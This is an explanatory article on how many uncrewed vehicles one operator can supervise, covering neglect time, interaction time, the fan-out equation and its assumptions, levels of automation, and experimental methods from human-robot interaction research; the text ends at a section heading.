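# Fan-out, neglect tolerance and models of how many vehicles one operator can supervise

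## What it means for one person to supervise many vehicles

Operator capacity is the number of uncrewed vehicles that one person, the operator, can supervise at the same time. The vehicles may be aircraft, ground robots, boats or loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they attack a target. Since the early 2000s, engineers and psychologists have tried to calculate this number from how long a vehicle can run without attention, how long the operator takes to attend to it, and how long it waits when the operator is busy or has not noticed that it needs help. The alternative to a formula is to test people in a simulator for every team size, mission and change of conditions. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, call that process expensive, time-consuming and ultimately impossible.

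### Why armed forces ask

By September 2004, some twenty types of uncrewed aircraft had flown more than 100,000 hours for the US-led coalitions in Afghanistan and Iraq. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) note in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that the Predator and the Shadow, two of the aircraft in heavy use, each still required a crew of two. They describe a military effort to move from several people per aircraft to several aircraft per person.

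The Pentagon put the question in writing in 2005. One goal in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) was to work with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US civil aviation regulator, on the "appropriate conditions and requirements" under which a single pilot could control several airborne aircraft at once. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues quote this line as grounds for a critical research need. In its own setting the line is more modest. It is the fifth of eight goals for getting military drones into civil airspace, in the company of items on reliability and secure radio links, and it asks when a regulator should give permission, which is a different matter from how many aircraft a person can handle. Nor was it an order. Dyke Weatherington, deputy director of the Pentagon's planning task force for uncrewed aircraft, told reporters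 that the roadmap did not direct "anybody to do anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*

Twenty years later the question was still open for civil aviation. NASA (2025) uses "m:N" for operations in which a small number m of remote pilots runs a larger number N of aircraft, and says that growing autonomy may eventually make them safe. A working group of government and industry identified communication with air traffic control as an obstacle. Remote pilots must deal with controllers routinely, mostly by voice, so an operator with ten aircraft could have to hold ten conversations.

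### Supervisory control

Nobody can steer ten aircraft by hand, so a person supervising several vehicles has to leave most of the control to computers. The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave this arrangement its standard name, supervisory control. The person sets goals and intervenes occasionally, while a computer controls the vehicles continuously and reports back.

Much of the early thinking about supervision concerned undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. An operator can move such an arm continuously with a joystick. Under supervisory control, the operator instead stores the steps for a task such as unscrewing a nut, presses a button and watches the arm work, ready to take over if the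 nut sticks.

A document from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A supervisor of several vehicles may have to do most of these for each vehicle, and it is easy to underestimate the time they take. For example, before an operator can help a stopped vehicle, they have to diagnose the problem by working out where the vehicle is and why it stopped, and it makes no progress in the meantime.

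An operator can supervise a second vehicle because supervision is intermittent, which leaves free time between interventions. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles), note that supervisory tasks in general are seldom continuous, so people can share their time between them. All models of operator capacity describe how many vehicles an operator can handle by using this free time.

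### Flying, navigating and managing the mission

Controlling an uncrewed aircraft involves three nested tasks. The innermost is flying, which means keeping the aircraft stable and moving within aerodynamic limits. The next is navigation, which covers the route, the time of arrival at a target and the avoidance of threats and no-fly zones. The outermost is managing the mission and payload by watching what the sensors pick up and deciding what to do about it. Alongside these tasks, someone or something must check that the aircraft's systems are healthy, though a busy operator will do so only occasionally.

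If an inner task fails, the outer ones fail too. An aircraft that stalls will not keep to its route, and an aircraft off its route will not reach the bridge it was meant to photograph. The reverse is not true, since an aircraft can fly well even if nobody looks at its pictures. The operator therefore has to attend to the inner tasks first, and one who gets the priorities wrong can lose the vehicle. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite numerous Predator crashes as examples.

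Flying an aircraft by hand takes so much attention that a person has little left for its route and mission, let alone for a second aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that one operator can control several aircraft only if a computer does all of the flying. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, every uncrewed aircraft already had the equipment for this in 2007. They considered the remaining obstacle mostly cultural, as some organizations still insisted that a human "fly" the vehicle.

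### Levels of automation

A computer can take over a task entirely, or it can do no more than suggest. Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of ten levels for the steps in between, and later researchers have used it widely. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues merge the ten levels into six groups:

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
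| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a selection | Chooses |
| 4–5 | Proposes one action and waits | Approves the action or refuses it |
| 6 | Announces one action and starts a clock | Vetoes the action in time, or lets it happen |
| 7–10 | Decides and acts by itself | Has no part in the decision |

Each task a vehicle performs has its own level of autonomy. The same aircraft may fly itself with no human involvement, propose route changes for the operator to approve, and leave the choice of targets entirely to a person. A single figure for the aircraft's autonomy would hide these differences. Cummings and Mitchell criticize earlier experiments for assigning one level to the whole system, which made it impossible to determine which kind of automation had reduced the operator's workload.

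Two of the rows matter most for supervising many vehicles. Under *management by consent* (levels 4 and 5), the computer proposes an action and acts only if the operator approves. In one design for uncrewed combat aircraft, the software draws up a plan, including which aircraft attacks which target and by what route, and the operator accepts it, rejects it or submits another.

Under *management by exception* (level 6), the computer announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. The US Army's Patriot air defence missile system had such a mode during the Iraq war and gave operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack on a target. In that mode, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues blame poor training and confusing, often incorrect displays. They also suspect automation bias, the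 habit of accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it.

The two schemes differ when the operator is busy with something else. Under consent, the vehicle waits until the operator responds to the request, which slows the mission down. Under exception, the action goes ahead on schedule, whether or not anyone has looked at it. Switching from consent to exception can therefore raise the number of vehicles one person nominally supervises without giving that person more time to think about each decision. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues accept management by exception for tasks such as shutting down a nuclear reactor close to a dangerous state, where delay is the main risk. They consider it dangerous in military command, where the computer's picture of the situation is much more likely to be wrong.

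### Four ways to count

"How many vehicles can one person control?" sounds like a question with one answer. It has at least four, depending on what one counts.

The simplest count is the number of vehicles assigned to the operator, which can include vehicles standing idle until the operator gets to them. If an operator can leave each vehicle alone for 90 seconds and must then give it 30 seconds of attention, serving six vehicles in turn takes three minutes. By the time the operator returns to the first one, it has run for 90 seconds and stood idle for 60. At any moment, one vehicle has the operator's attention, three are running on their last instructions and two are waiting.

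A second count includes only the vehicles that are working. This is closer to what researchers usually mean by *fan-out*, the number of vehicles one operator can keep working at once. Even this count can overstate what a team is accomplishing, because activity is easier to observe than usefulness. Crandall and Cummings object to one way of estimating fan-out because it averages the number of active robots without considering whether they are doing useful work, so a robot driving down the wrong corridor counts as much as one on its way to the goal.

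One can also count only the vehicles whose performance stays above a chosen standard, but the resulting figure means little unless the standard is stated. A patrol boat that may stray 50 metres from its track can go longer without attention than one that may stray only ten, so the same operator, using the same boats and screen, can supervise more of them under the looser standard.

The fourth count is the number of vehicles that gives the best result for the whole mission. Crandall and Cummings built a simulation in which robots fetch objects out of a maze within eight minutes, and the team's score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time runs out. An extra robot may bring out another object, or the operator may forget it in the maze, so the best team size depends on the value of a robot relative to an object. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe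 a different measure for combat aircraft, a total cost that includes fuel, missed targets and the delays caused by inefficient human decisions. By either measure, the best number may leave several vehicles idle if vehicles are cheap and targets are scarce.

The word "control" is as ambiguous as "how many". An air traffic controller keeps aircraft safely apart but has no mission to manage. Someone who redirects cruise missiles in flight may choose among targets and leave all the flying and navigation to the missile. Both supervise a number of vehicles, but the numbers measure different work. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed published capacity figures and doubted that they could be meaningfully compared across such fields, because the experiments differed in what counted as control and in how much automation they provided. Most of the experiments had also relied on expert observers to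 judge whether the operator was coping, which is a reasonable way to assess one test but gives no basis for predicting the result of another.

### Identical and independent vehicles

Most models simplify the problem by assuming that the vehicles are all alike and perform independent tasks. Crandall and Cummings state both assumptions openly, and Cummings and Mitchell limit their work to "independent and homogenous" aircraft.

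If the vehicles are alike, one set of measurements describes all of them, and any five should need about the same amount of supervision. In a mixed group, the workload also depends on which vehicles are included. A ground robot that gets stuck at every kerb, for example, may take more of the operator's time than two slow aircraft on long patrols combined. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues expected future operations to mix vehicle types, and suggested that the variety of the work might in the end limit operators more than the number of vehicles.

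If the vehicles are independent, the attention each one needs does not depend on what the others are doing, and the operator's total workload is the sum of the work each vehicle requires. Two robots that must lift a beam together are not independent. Neither are two aircraft that must arrive over a target one minute apart, since a delay to the first creates work for the operator on the second.

Vehicles that are independent in this sense can still need the operator at the same time, and an operator who attends to one neglects the rest. In the simulation that Cummings and Mitchell used, four aircraft have separate schedules, but two of them can reach the moment to arm or fire together. One version of the simulation's software searches the coming schedule for such bottlenecks and warns the operator. Averages can hide this problem, because an operator may have enough time for four vehicles over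 an hour and still be unable to serve two of them in the same ten seconds.

The basic fan-out equation estimates how many vehicles one operator can supervise, using only neglect time (how long a vehicle can go unattended) and interaction time (how long attending to it takes). Experiments can compare this estimate with the measured number. Wait time corrects the estimate for vehicles that need help and do not get it, and queueing theory explains how such waits build up. The number also depends on what share of working time an operator can be busy before performance suffers, and on how operators choose which vehicle to attend to. Including coordination demand, the extra time that vehicles take when they depend on one another, removes the assumption that they are independent. Greater vehicle autonomy changes the times used in the equation. Air traffic control is a long-established case of one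 person responsible for many aircraft, and the same arithmetic can be applied to the approval of weapon engagements by counting decisions instead of vehicles.

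## Neglect time and interaction time

A vehicle that can run for 90 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it has a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds. Both times depend on the vehicle, the operator, the screen, the surroundings and the loss of performance chosen as acceptable.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time for which an operator can ignore a robot "before its performance drops below a threshold", and interaction time as the expected time for which the operator must interact with the robot "to bring it to peak performance". Both are averages over many occasions, so a particular robot may fail well before its neglect time is up. Where a single failure would be serious, Crandall and colleagues suggest that a designer could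 set the threshold by another rule, such as 90% confidence that the robot will not fail.

Both definitions require a measure of performance at every moment. For a robot driving to a goal in a maze, the researchers divided the progress it was making by the progress it would make at top speed along the best route. A score of 1 means the robot is progressing as fast as it could, and 0 means it is making no progress. They measured distance to the goal along the shortest open path, so a robot speeding into a dead end scores below zero.

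### How performance falls and recovers

The *neglect-impact curve* plots a robot's expected performance against the time since the operator turned away. The curve drops almost vertically for a robot steered by joystick. It is flat for a fully autonomous robot, but Crandall and colleagues drew it at a lower level because the autonomous robots of the time performed worse than a robot under a person's direct control. For most robots that need occasional help, the curve slopes down more gradually than it does for a joystick-steered robot.

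The slope is an average, and a single robot may behave differently. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a simple robot that drives straight ahead until it meets an obstacle. On any one trip, its performance stays high and then drops suddenly to zero. The obstacles lie at different distances, so the average over many trips declines gradually. A reading of 40% on such a curve may mean that four robots in ten are still driving at full speed and the rest have stopped.

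A neglected robot's performance falls faster in more complex surroundings. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) tested point-to-point control, in which the operator tells a robot what to do at the next intersection. In an easy simulated maze, expected performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 during 30 seconds of neglect. With more junctions and clutter, it started at about 0.42 and was close to zero after 12 seconds.

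The *interface-efficiency curve* plots expected performance against the time since the operator turned back to the robot. During the first seconds, called the switching interval, performance may keep falling while the operator catches up with the robot's situation. How quickly it then recovers depends on the controls. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich (2003) found that operators with a joystick brought a robot to high performance within a few seconds. Point-to-point control took about ten seconds longer, as did scripted control, in which the operator places a series of markers on a map for the robot to follow.

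Scripted robots did not quite fit the definition of interaction time. Their performance peaked a few seconds after the operator had left, because a robot had to turn towards its first marker before it could make progress, and operators trusted it to do so on its own. Crandall and colleagues therefore calculated interaction times using the average time that operators chose to spend on a robot after a given period of neglect.

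### How a threshold fixes both times

Someone must choose the lowest acceptable performance before reading a neglect time or an interaction time off these curves. Suppose a vehicle is performing at 100% when its operator turns away, and then loses half a percentage point every second. When the operator returns, they need 10 seconds to catch up, during which the loss continues. Performance then rises by 2.5 points a second until it is back at 100%.

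With a lenient threshold of 50%, performance falls to the threshold after 100 seconds. The operator must return 10 seconds earlier to catch up, so the neglect time is 90 seconds. Performance then takes 20 seconds to climb back to 100%, so the interaction time is 30 seconds, including the 10 seconds of catching up.

With a strict threshold of 80%, performance falls to the threshold after 40 seconds, and the operator must return after 30 seconds. The climb takes only 8 seconds, and the total interaction time is 18 seconds.

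| Threshold | Neglect time | Interaction time | Share of the operator's time | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 s | 30 s | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 30 s | 18 s | 37.5% | 90% |

The vehicle, screen and operator are the same in both rows. The strict threshold raises average performance by 15 points and takes 50% more of the operator's time. In this example, all of the extra time goes on catching up. Under either threshold, the operator spends ten minutes of each hour raising the vehicle's performance, but has to catch up 75 times under the strict threshold and 30 times under the lenient one. With a threshold of 95%, catching up would use the whole margin and the operator could never look away. Crandall met this problem with point-to-point control in some of the more complex mazes, where any neglect let performance drop too far.

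Real curves are less regular than these straight lines, and a longer absence does not always mean a longer interaction. Crandall compared point-to-point robots after 10, 20 and 30 seconds of neglect, and found little difference in their performance once the operator had been back for four or five seconds. Crandall attributed this to operators reading the situation from the screen rather than relying on memory. With scripted robots, operators spent about as long on a robot after 40 seconds away as after 20, but considerably longer after 60, because by then the robot had often reached its goal and needed a new series of markers.

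Crandall and colleagues' account of the curves also leaves the boundary between neglect time and interaction time slightly unclear. Neglect time could end when the operator turns back to the vehicle or when performance begins to climb again. In the lenient case above, the second reading would give 100 seconds of neglect and 20 of interaction, although the operator is busy with the vehicle for 30 seconds either way. Counting the time spent catching up as interaction time avoids understating the operator's work.

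### Attention demand

A vehicle's *attention demand* is the share of the operator's time it takes, IT/(IT + NT). For the vehicle with 90 seconds of neglect time and 30 of interaction time, it is 30/120, or 25%. Olsen and Goodrich call the remaining 75% free time. Driving a car has an attention demand close to 100%.

A designer can lower the demand by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change that improves one may worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders as statements in formal logic and can then reason for a long time without help. Writing the orders might take so much effort that the operator would have less free time than before.

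More attention does not always improve performance. In Crandall's easy mazes, the average performance of point-to-point robots rose until attention demand reached about 50%, and then fell. At 30% it was only slightly below its peak, so an operator with other work would lose little performance by stopping there. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, found a similar peak in a separate study of 13 people exploring mazes.

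The ratio leaves out how often the operator has to return to the vehicle. A vehicle with 9 seconds of neglect time and 3 seconds of interaction time also has an attention demand of 25%, but the operator has to attend to it every 12 seconds instead of every two minutes.

Some recent robots need far less attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long a learning robot ran by itself and how long a person then spent intervening. In a task with a disk, the robot ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of help, an attention demand of less than 1%. In a task with a test tube, it ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, or about 3%. From these figures, the researchers estimated that ten robots would take up 8.5% of a shared operator's time in the first task and 30.8% in the second. They divided the intervention time by the running time alone, not by the sum of the two. This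 makes little difference for such robots, but it would put the vehicle with 90 seconds of neglect time and 30 seconds of interaction time at 33% instead of 25%. The estimates also come from tests of a single robot.

### Measuring the times with a competing task

To measure how neglect affects a robot, researchers have to divert its operator's attention. The secondary-task method does this by giving the operator something else to do. In the simplest version, the operator controls one robot and also does arithmetic.

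In Crandall's first test of this kind, four participants used a joystick to drive a real robot around a floor of a university building. In their spare moments they could call up two-digit addition problems, with five seconds to answer each. Under one control scheme the robot just obeyed the joystick, while under the other it combined the joystick's direction with its own sonar readings to steer around obstacles. With the sonar's help, participants spent 57% of their time on arithmetic, compared with 38% without it, and answered more of the problems correctly. They also drove better, reaching 85% of the best possible performance instead of 63%. The sample was very small, but all four participants did better with the assisted robot on every measure.

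That test showed how much attention people could spare, but the participants chose when to look away. To trace the two curves, the researchers had to control the length of each absence, so they ran a simulation with 40 students who had never driven the robots. An operator could attend to a robot for as long as they liked and then press a button to leave it. The computer then picked a random neglect time and locked the operator out until it had passed. These times ranged from 5 to 30 seconds for point-to-point robots and from 10 to 60 seconds for scripted ones. Meanwhile, the operator looked after a second robot or, if both were locked, did arithmetic.

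The study consisted of 120 ten-minute sessions in 20 mazes. In a moderately complex maze, scripted robots were still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while joystick and point-to-point robots were at or near zero. To keep average performance at about 30%, operators had to attend to a joystick robot almost constantly, and a point-to-point robot needed much more attention than a scripted one.

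Crandall and colleagues then repeated the measurements with a real robot in a condemned building, using boxes as obstacles. Eight students with some experience of driving the robot took part, and Tetris replaced the arithmetic. Scripted control again tolerated neglect better, but point-to-point control now reached higher performance while the operator was attending to the robot. The researchers attributed the change largely to the robot's poor estimate of its own position, so a marker on the map did not always match the right place in the building. The ranking of two control schemes in a simulator may therefore not hold with a real robot.

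The method takes a lot of work, so Crandall also estimated the curves from only three people per control scheme. These estimates were usually within 0.2 of those from the full study. That is a large error when peak performance is around 0.6, although scripted control still came out ahead of point-to-point control.

The lockout shows what happens to a robot during an absence of known length, but it also prevents the operator from choosing when to return. The resulting neglect time is therefore how long an operator could stay away, which may be longer than they would choose to.

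### Activity time

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, found that this difference was large. They first measured neglect time without a user, by placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it arrived or stopped making progress. The results did not fit their equation for the number of robots a person can control. When they watched videotapes of people using the robots, they saw that they had consistently overestimated neglect time, and identified three reasons.

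People often stepped in early. A robot heading for a dead end could run unattended until it got stuck, but a user who saw the dead end coming would redirect it sooner. People also doubted that a robot could get around small obstacles by itself, so they set it short, safe goals that it soon reached. Sometimes they watched a robot while it worked, for instance to make sure that it did not overshoot. A robot being watched is active but not neglected, and Olsen and Wood had no good measure of how much of its activity overlapped with the user's attention.

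More recent evidence supports the first two reasons. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they chose to intervene, which they could do once per tunnel. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to recover on its own. The novices' robots did not cover a significantly larger area than a robot left entirely alone. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the study provides little evidence about experts. Even so, the same robot had a shorter neglect time in practice when a novice supervised it.

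Olsen and Wood therefore turned to *activity time*, which is easier to measure. It runs from the moment a user gives a robot a command until the robot stops making effective progress or receives another command. Early interventions and overcautious goals shorten it, so it reflects their effects without a separate adjustment. Activity time (AT) is related to interaction time (IT) and neglect time (NT) by AT = O×IT + NT, where the overlap O is the fraction of interaction time during which the robot is also active.

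A car and a factory robot are the two extremes. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers it, so O is 1, and its neglect time is so short that its activity time is barely longer than its interaction time. A factory robot does no work during a day of setup, so O is 0, but it may then run for months, and all of its activity time is neglect time. For a vehicle with 90 seconds of neglect time and 30 seconds of interaction time, activity time is 90 seconds if the vehicle stops during the interaction, 120 seconds if it keeps working throughout, and 105 seconds if it works for half of the interaction.

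Measuring activity time requires a way to tell whether a robot is making progress. This was simple in Olsen and Wood's mazes, where a moving robot was always getting closer to the goal its user had set. It is harder with a robot that may take a detour to avoid danger. A longer activity time is also not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can neglect a robot for longer if it drives more slowly, which is no help if the aim is to reach a target quickly.

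Researchers still use activity time, though not always in the original sense. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, defines it as the average interval between required interactions. Each drone needed a pilot about once every 263 seconds, to launch it after charging, change its route, or take manual control after a collision warning or the loss of GPS. The researchers combined this figure with interaction times from three preliminary studies to estimate that one person could handle about 10 drones, then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. The interval between interactions can include time a drone spends on the ground waiting for someone to launch it, which Olsen and Wood would not count as activity.

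### The four parts of interaction time

Interaction time is the hardest of these quantities to observe, because most of it passes in the operator's head. A computer can log when someone clicks on a robot, but not when they began to think about it. Olsen and Wood divide the time into at least four parts:

1. *Monitoring and selection*: reviewing all the robots and deciding which one needs attention next.
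2. *Context switching*: recalling or working out the chosen robot's goal and situation.
3. *Problem solving*: deciding what the robot should do.
4. *Giving the command*: turning that decision into movements of a mouse, joystick or other control.

Ordinary desktop software mostly involves the last two. Olsen and Wood found that with several robots, giving the command was a minor part of interaction time, so better command controls alone would save little time.

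Software can shorten each part of interaction time, but it can also waste the operator's time. A program that always sends the operator to the robot making the least progress may keep choosing one with a broken wheel that the operator should abandon. A suggested route saves the operator from planning one, but if the route is bad, the operator has to notice that before planning another. Context switching may take longer when a program selects the robot, because the operator does not know why that robot needs help.

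The first two parts tend to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more robots to review and their situations are more varied. Problem solving depends mainly on how difficult the task is and how much the robot can do for itself. An interaction time measured with a single vehicle is therefore likely to be an underestimate for an operator supervising ten.

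## The fan-out equation and its assumptions

While one vehicle runs unattended, its operator can look after others. If all the vehicles are identical and independent, the number of others is the number of interaction times that fit into one neglect time, or NT/IT. Adding the original vehicle gives the fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

In Crandall and colleagues' derivation of the equation, a vehicle with 90 seconds of neglect time and 30 seconds of interaction time leaves the operator time for three interactions with other vehicles, so one operator can supervise four vehicles.

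The operator attends to each of the four vehicles in turn for 30 seconds, with no idle time, and returns to the first after two minutes, just as its 90 seconds of neglect time run out. A fifth vehicle would lengthen the round to 150 seconds and leave each vehicle unattended for 120 seconds, which is 30 seconds too long.

Olsen and Goodrich derived the same equation from attention demand, the fraction of the operator's time that each vehicle takes. If each vehicle takes 25%, the operator can supervise 1/0.25, or four vehicles. Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so either doubling neglect time to 180 seconds or halving interaction time to 15 seconds raises it from four to seven. If the result is not a whole number, the operator has some spare time, but not enough for another vehicle.

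Fan-out also depends on the performance threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% cut the same vehicle's neglect time to 30 seconds and its interaction time to 18 seconds, giving a fan-out of 2.67, or two whole vehicles. Two vehicles working at an average of 90% accomplish less than four working at 75%, so the stricter standard lowers the team's total output. Crandall and colleagues therefore choose the thresholds that give the highest total performance among the teams an operator can manage.

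### The second form

Olsen and Wood wrote the equation with activity time instead of neglect time, as FO = AT/IT. Since AT = O×IT + NT, where O is the overlap between activity and interaction, this is the same as

FO = NT/IT + O

The two forms agree if the vehicle works throughout the interaction. Its activity time is then 120 seconds, and 120/30 is four. If the vehicle stops during the interaction, its activity time is 90 seconds and the second form gives three.

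The forms differ in this case because they count either all the vehicles the operator can look after or only those that are working. The operator can still look after four vehicles in turn, but one is always standing still while the operator attends to it, so only three are working. Every 30 seconds of attention produces 90 seconds of activity, so a constantly busy operator keeps an average of three vehicles working, even if more are waiting.

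The two forms never differ by more than one vehicle, which hardly matters when neglect time is many times longer than interaction time. But the difference matters a great deal for a vehicle that stops for a 30-second interaction and then runs for only 15 seconds, because the first form gives a fan-out of 1.5 and the second gives 0.5. A fan-out of 0.5 means that the operator cannot keep even one such vehicle working all the time.

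### Mixed teams

A team of different kinds of vehicles has no single neglect time or interaction time to put into the equation. Crandall and colleagues instead test whether an operator can manage a particular team by checking whether each vehicle's neglect time is at least as long as the interaction times of all the other vehicles combined.

Suppose an operator supervises an aircraft, a patrol boat and a ground robot. The robot can run alone for 60 seconds on an open floor, but only 20 seconds in a cluttered building.

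| Vehicle | Neglect time | Interaction time | Time the other two take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| Boat | 120 s | 20 s | 50 s |
| Ground robot, open floor | 60 s | 20 s | 50 s |
| Ground robot, cluttered building | 20 s | 20 s | 50 s |

When the robot is on the open floor, all three neglect times are long enough, so the team is feasible. In the cluttered building, the robot's neglect time is too short. Changing the order of service would not help, because a single interaction with the aircraft takes 30 seconds.

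In their earlier study of maze exploration, Crandall and colleagues required only that the vehicles' attention demands total no more than 100%. The team in the cluttered building meets this condition, with a total of about 89%. The operator has enough time overall but cannot give attention where it is needed every 20 seconds. For identical vehicles, the two tests always give the same result.

The stricter test can also reject a team that would work, because it assumes the operator visits each vehicle only once per round. If the robot could run alone for 40 seconds, the team would fail the test, since the other two vehicles together take 50. But the operator could attend to the aircraft, the robot, the boat and then the robot again. This round takes 90 seconds and never leaves the robot alone for more than 30.

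### What has to be true

The equation gives the right number of vehicles if six assumptions hold: neglect time and interaction time do not vary, the vehicles are independent, interaction time does not grow with the number of vehicles, switching between vehicles takes no time, the operator notices every need at once, and there is enough work for another vehicle.

Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, object that several robots may need help at once when actual times vary around their averages. Suppose that half of all interactions take 15 seconds and half take 45. The average is still 30, but the three interactions that must fit into a vehicle's 90 seconds now take 105 or 135 seconds half of the time. An operator with four vehicles will therefore often be late, though one with three never will be, because two interactions take at most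 90 seconds. Queueing theory describes the waits that occur when requests arrive at random.

Coordination demand lowers fan-out when vehicles depend on one another, but dependence can also make the operator's work easier. Crandall and colleagues count robots as dependent if one can do another's job. In one of their experiments, where any robot could collect any goal, busy operators spread the robots over the maze and ignored those with no goal nearby.

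If interactions lengthen as the team grows, the equation overestimates how many vehicles one operator can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich expected the effort of finding the right robot to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of fan-out, and possibly faster than fan-out itself. They thought the work of understanding each robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

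If each additional vehicle adds three seconds to every interaction, an operator can manage three vehicles instead of four when the neglect time is 90 seconds. With four vehicles, the interaction time rises from 30 to 39 seconds, so three interactions take 117 seconds, which exceeds the neglect time. The loss is much greater for more autonomous vehicles. With a neglect time of 900 seconds, the basic equation gives 31 vehicles, but the same three-second increase reduces the number to 14.

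Interactions may not lengthen in this way. Crandall and Cummings found that they were slightly shorter in larger teams. Neglect time changed much more, partly because operators with few robots kept interrupting them to adjust their routes. The neglect time measured in a small team may therefore be too short to predict how many vehicles the same person could supervise.

Switching takes extra time if the operator needs longer to catch up with a vehicle than when interaction time was measured, for instance because the competing task was different. Crandall and colleagues did not study this effect. If every switch adds five seconds to the measured interaction time, a round of four vehicles lasts 140 seconds and leaves each one alone for 110, so the operator can manage only three. Vehicles with 9 seconds of neglect time and 3 of interaction time also have a predicted fan-out of four, but with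 the same delay the operator could manage only one.

An operator can also have free time and still leave a vehicle idle. If the predicted fan-out is four, two vehicles take up only half of the operator's time, but one may stand still for a minute while the operator watches the other. Later versions of the equation add a term for such delays.

Even an operator who notices a need at once may misjudge how long a vehicle can run alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neglect time mixes two quantities: how long a robot can operate by itself and how long a person believes it can. An operator who returns after 45 seconds to a vehicle that could have run for 90 can supervise only two such vehicles instead of four. An operator who leaves it for 120 seconds returns 30 seconds too late.

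Finally, there may not be enough work for another vehicle. Olsen and Goodrich call this *task saturation* and give two causes. A mission may have too few jobs. If there are only two targets, for example, sending four robots achieves no more than sending two. The area may also be too crowded, as when all the robots start in one corner and block each other. In a search, only so many robots can work along the edge of the unexplored area. In all these cases, the measured fan-out is lower even though the operator's capacity is the same.

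### An upper bound and a way to compare designs

Crandall and colleagues call the equation's result an upper bound. The calculation already allocates every second of the operator's time, so any delay or extra work lowers the number of robots the operator can manage. Perkins and colleagues likewise treat the robots' own ability as the limit, and expect actual fan-out to fall further below it as the operator's beliefs about the robots become less accurate.

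The bound applies only if the operator deals with one vehicle at a time. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation from the University of West Florida, criticizes older models for this restriction. If one 30-second interaction could direct a group of three vehicles, and each group could run alone for 90 seconds, an operator could supervise four groups, or twelve vehicles.

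Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concludes that fan-out is a *lower* bound on the maximum team size whenever times vary or robots differ, the opposite of Crandall and colleagues' conclusion. Mau and Dolan's simulations, in which an operator could choose to deal with short jobs first, give this view some support. In one case, neglect time was 180 units and interactions averaged 5, 25 or 45 units, so about seven average interactions would fit into one neglect time. The simulated operator served 6.6 robots in that time when taking them in order of arrival, and 11 when favouring short jobs.

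Those 11 are the robots served within one neglect time, out of a group of 25. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that robots with long jobs tended to wait at the back. Choosing short jobs first gets more robots moving sooner, but does not reduce the total work. If five identical vehicles each need an average of 30 seconds of attention in every 120, together they need 150 seconds of the operator's time, so some must wait whatever the order. Fan-out is therefore still an upper bound on the number of identical vehicles that an operator can serve indefinitely, one at a time, without making any wait. An operator can supervise more if some waiting is acceptable.

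Olsen and Wood wanted to know whether one way of controlling robots was better than another, and considered a tool for comparison sufficient. Since they could not observe interaction time directly, they rearranged the equation to calculate *interaction effort*, AT/FO, a relative measure of the work each robot required. If activity time stays at 120 seconds and a new screen raises the number of active vehicles from three to four, interaction effort falls from 40 to 30. The improvement must come from the screen, since the vehicles run no longer than before.

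The same reasoning applies to choosing a team. Crandall and colleagues found that their predictions ranked teams in almost the right order even when the predicted performance was somewhat wrong.

Such comparisons can still mislead if the equation omits a demand on the operator's time that affects one design more than the other. Suppose a designer replaces the vehicle that has 90 seconds of neglect time and 30 of interaction time with one that has 12 and 3. Predicted fan-out rises from four to five. But if switching between vehicles takes five seconds, the number the operator can manage falls from three to one.

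## Predicted and measured fan-out

To test the fan-out equation, researchers compare its prediction with a measured fan-out. Olsen and Wood describe two ways to measure fan-out. One is to give people larger and larger teams of vehicles until the results stop improving. The other is to give them far more vehicles than they can use and count how many are active.

### The plateau and the active count

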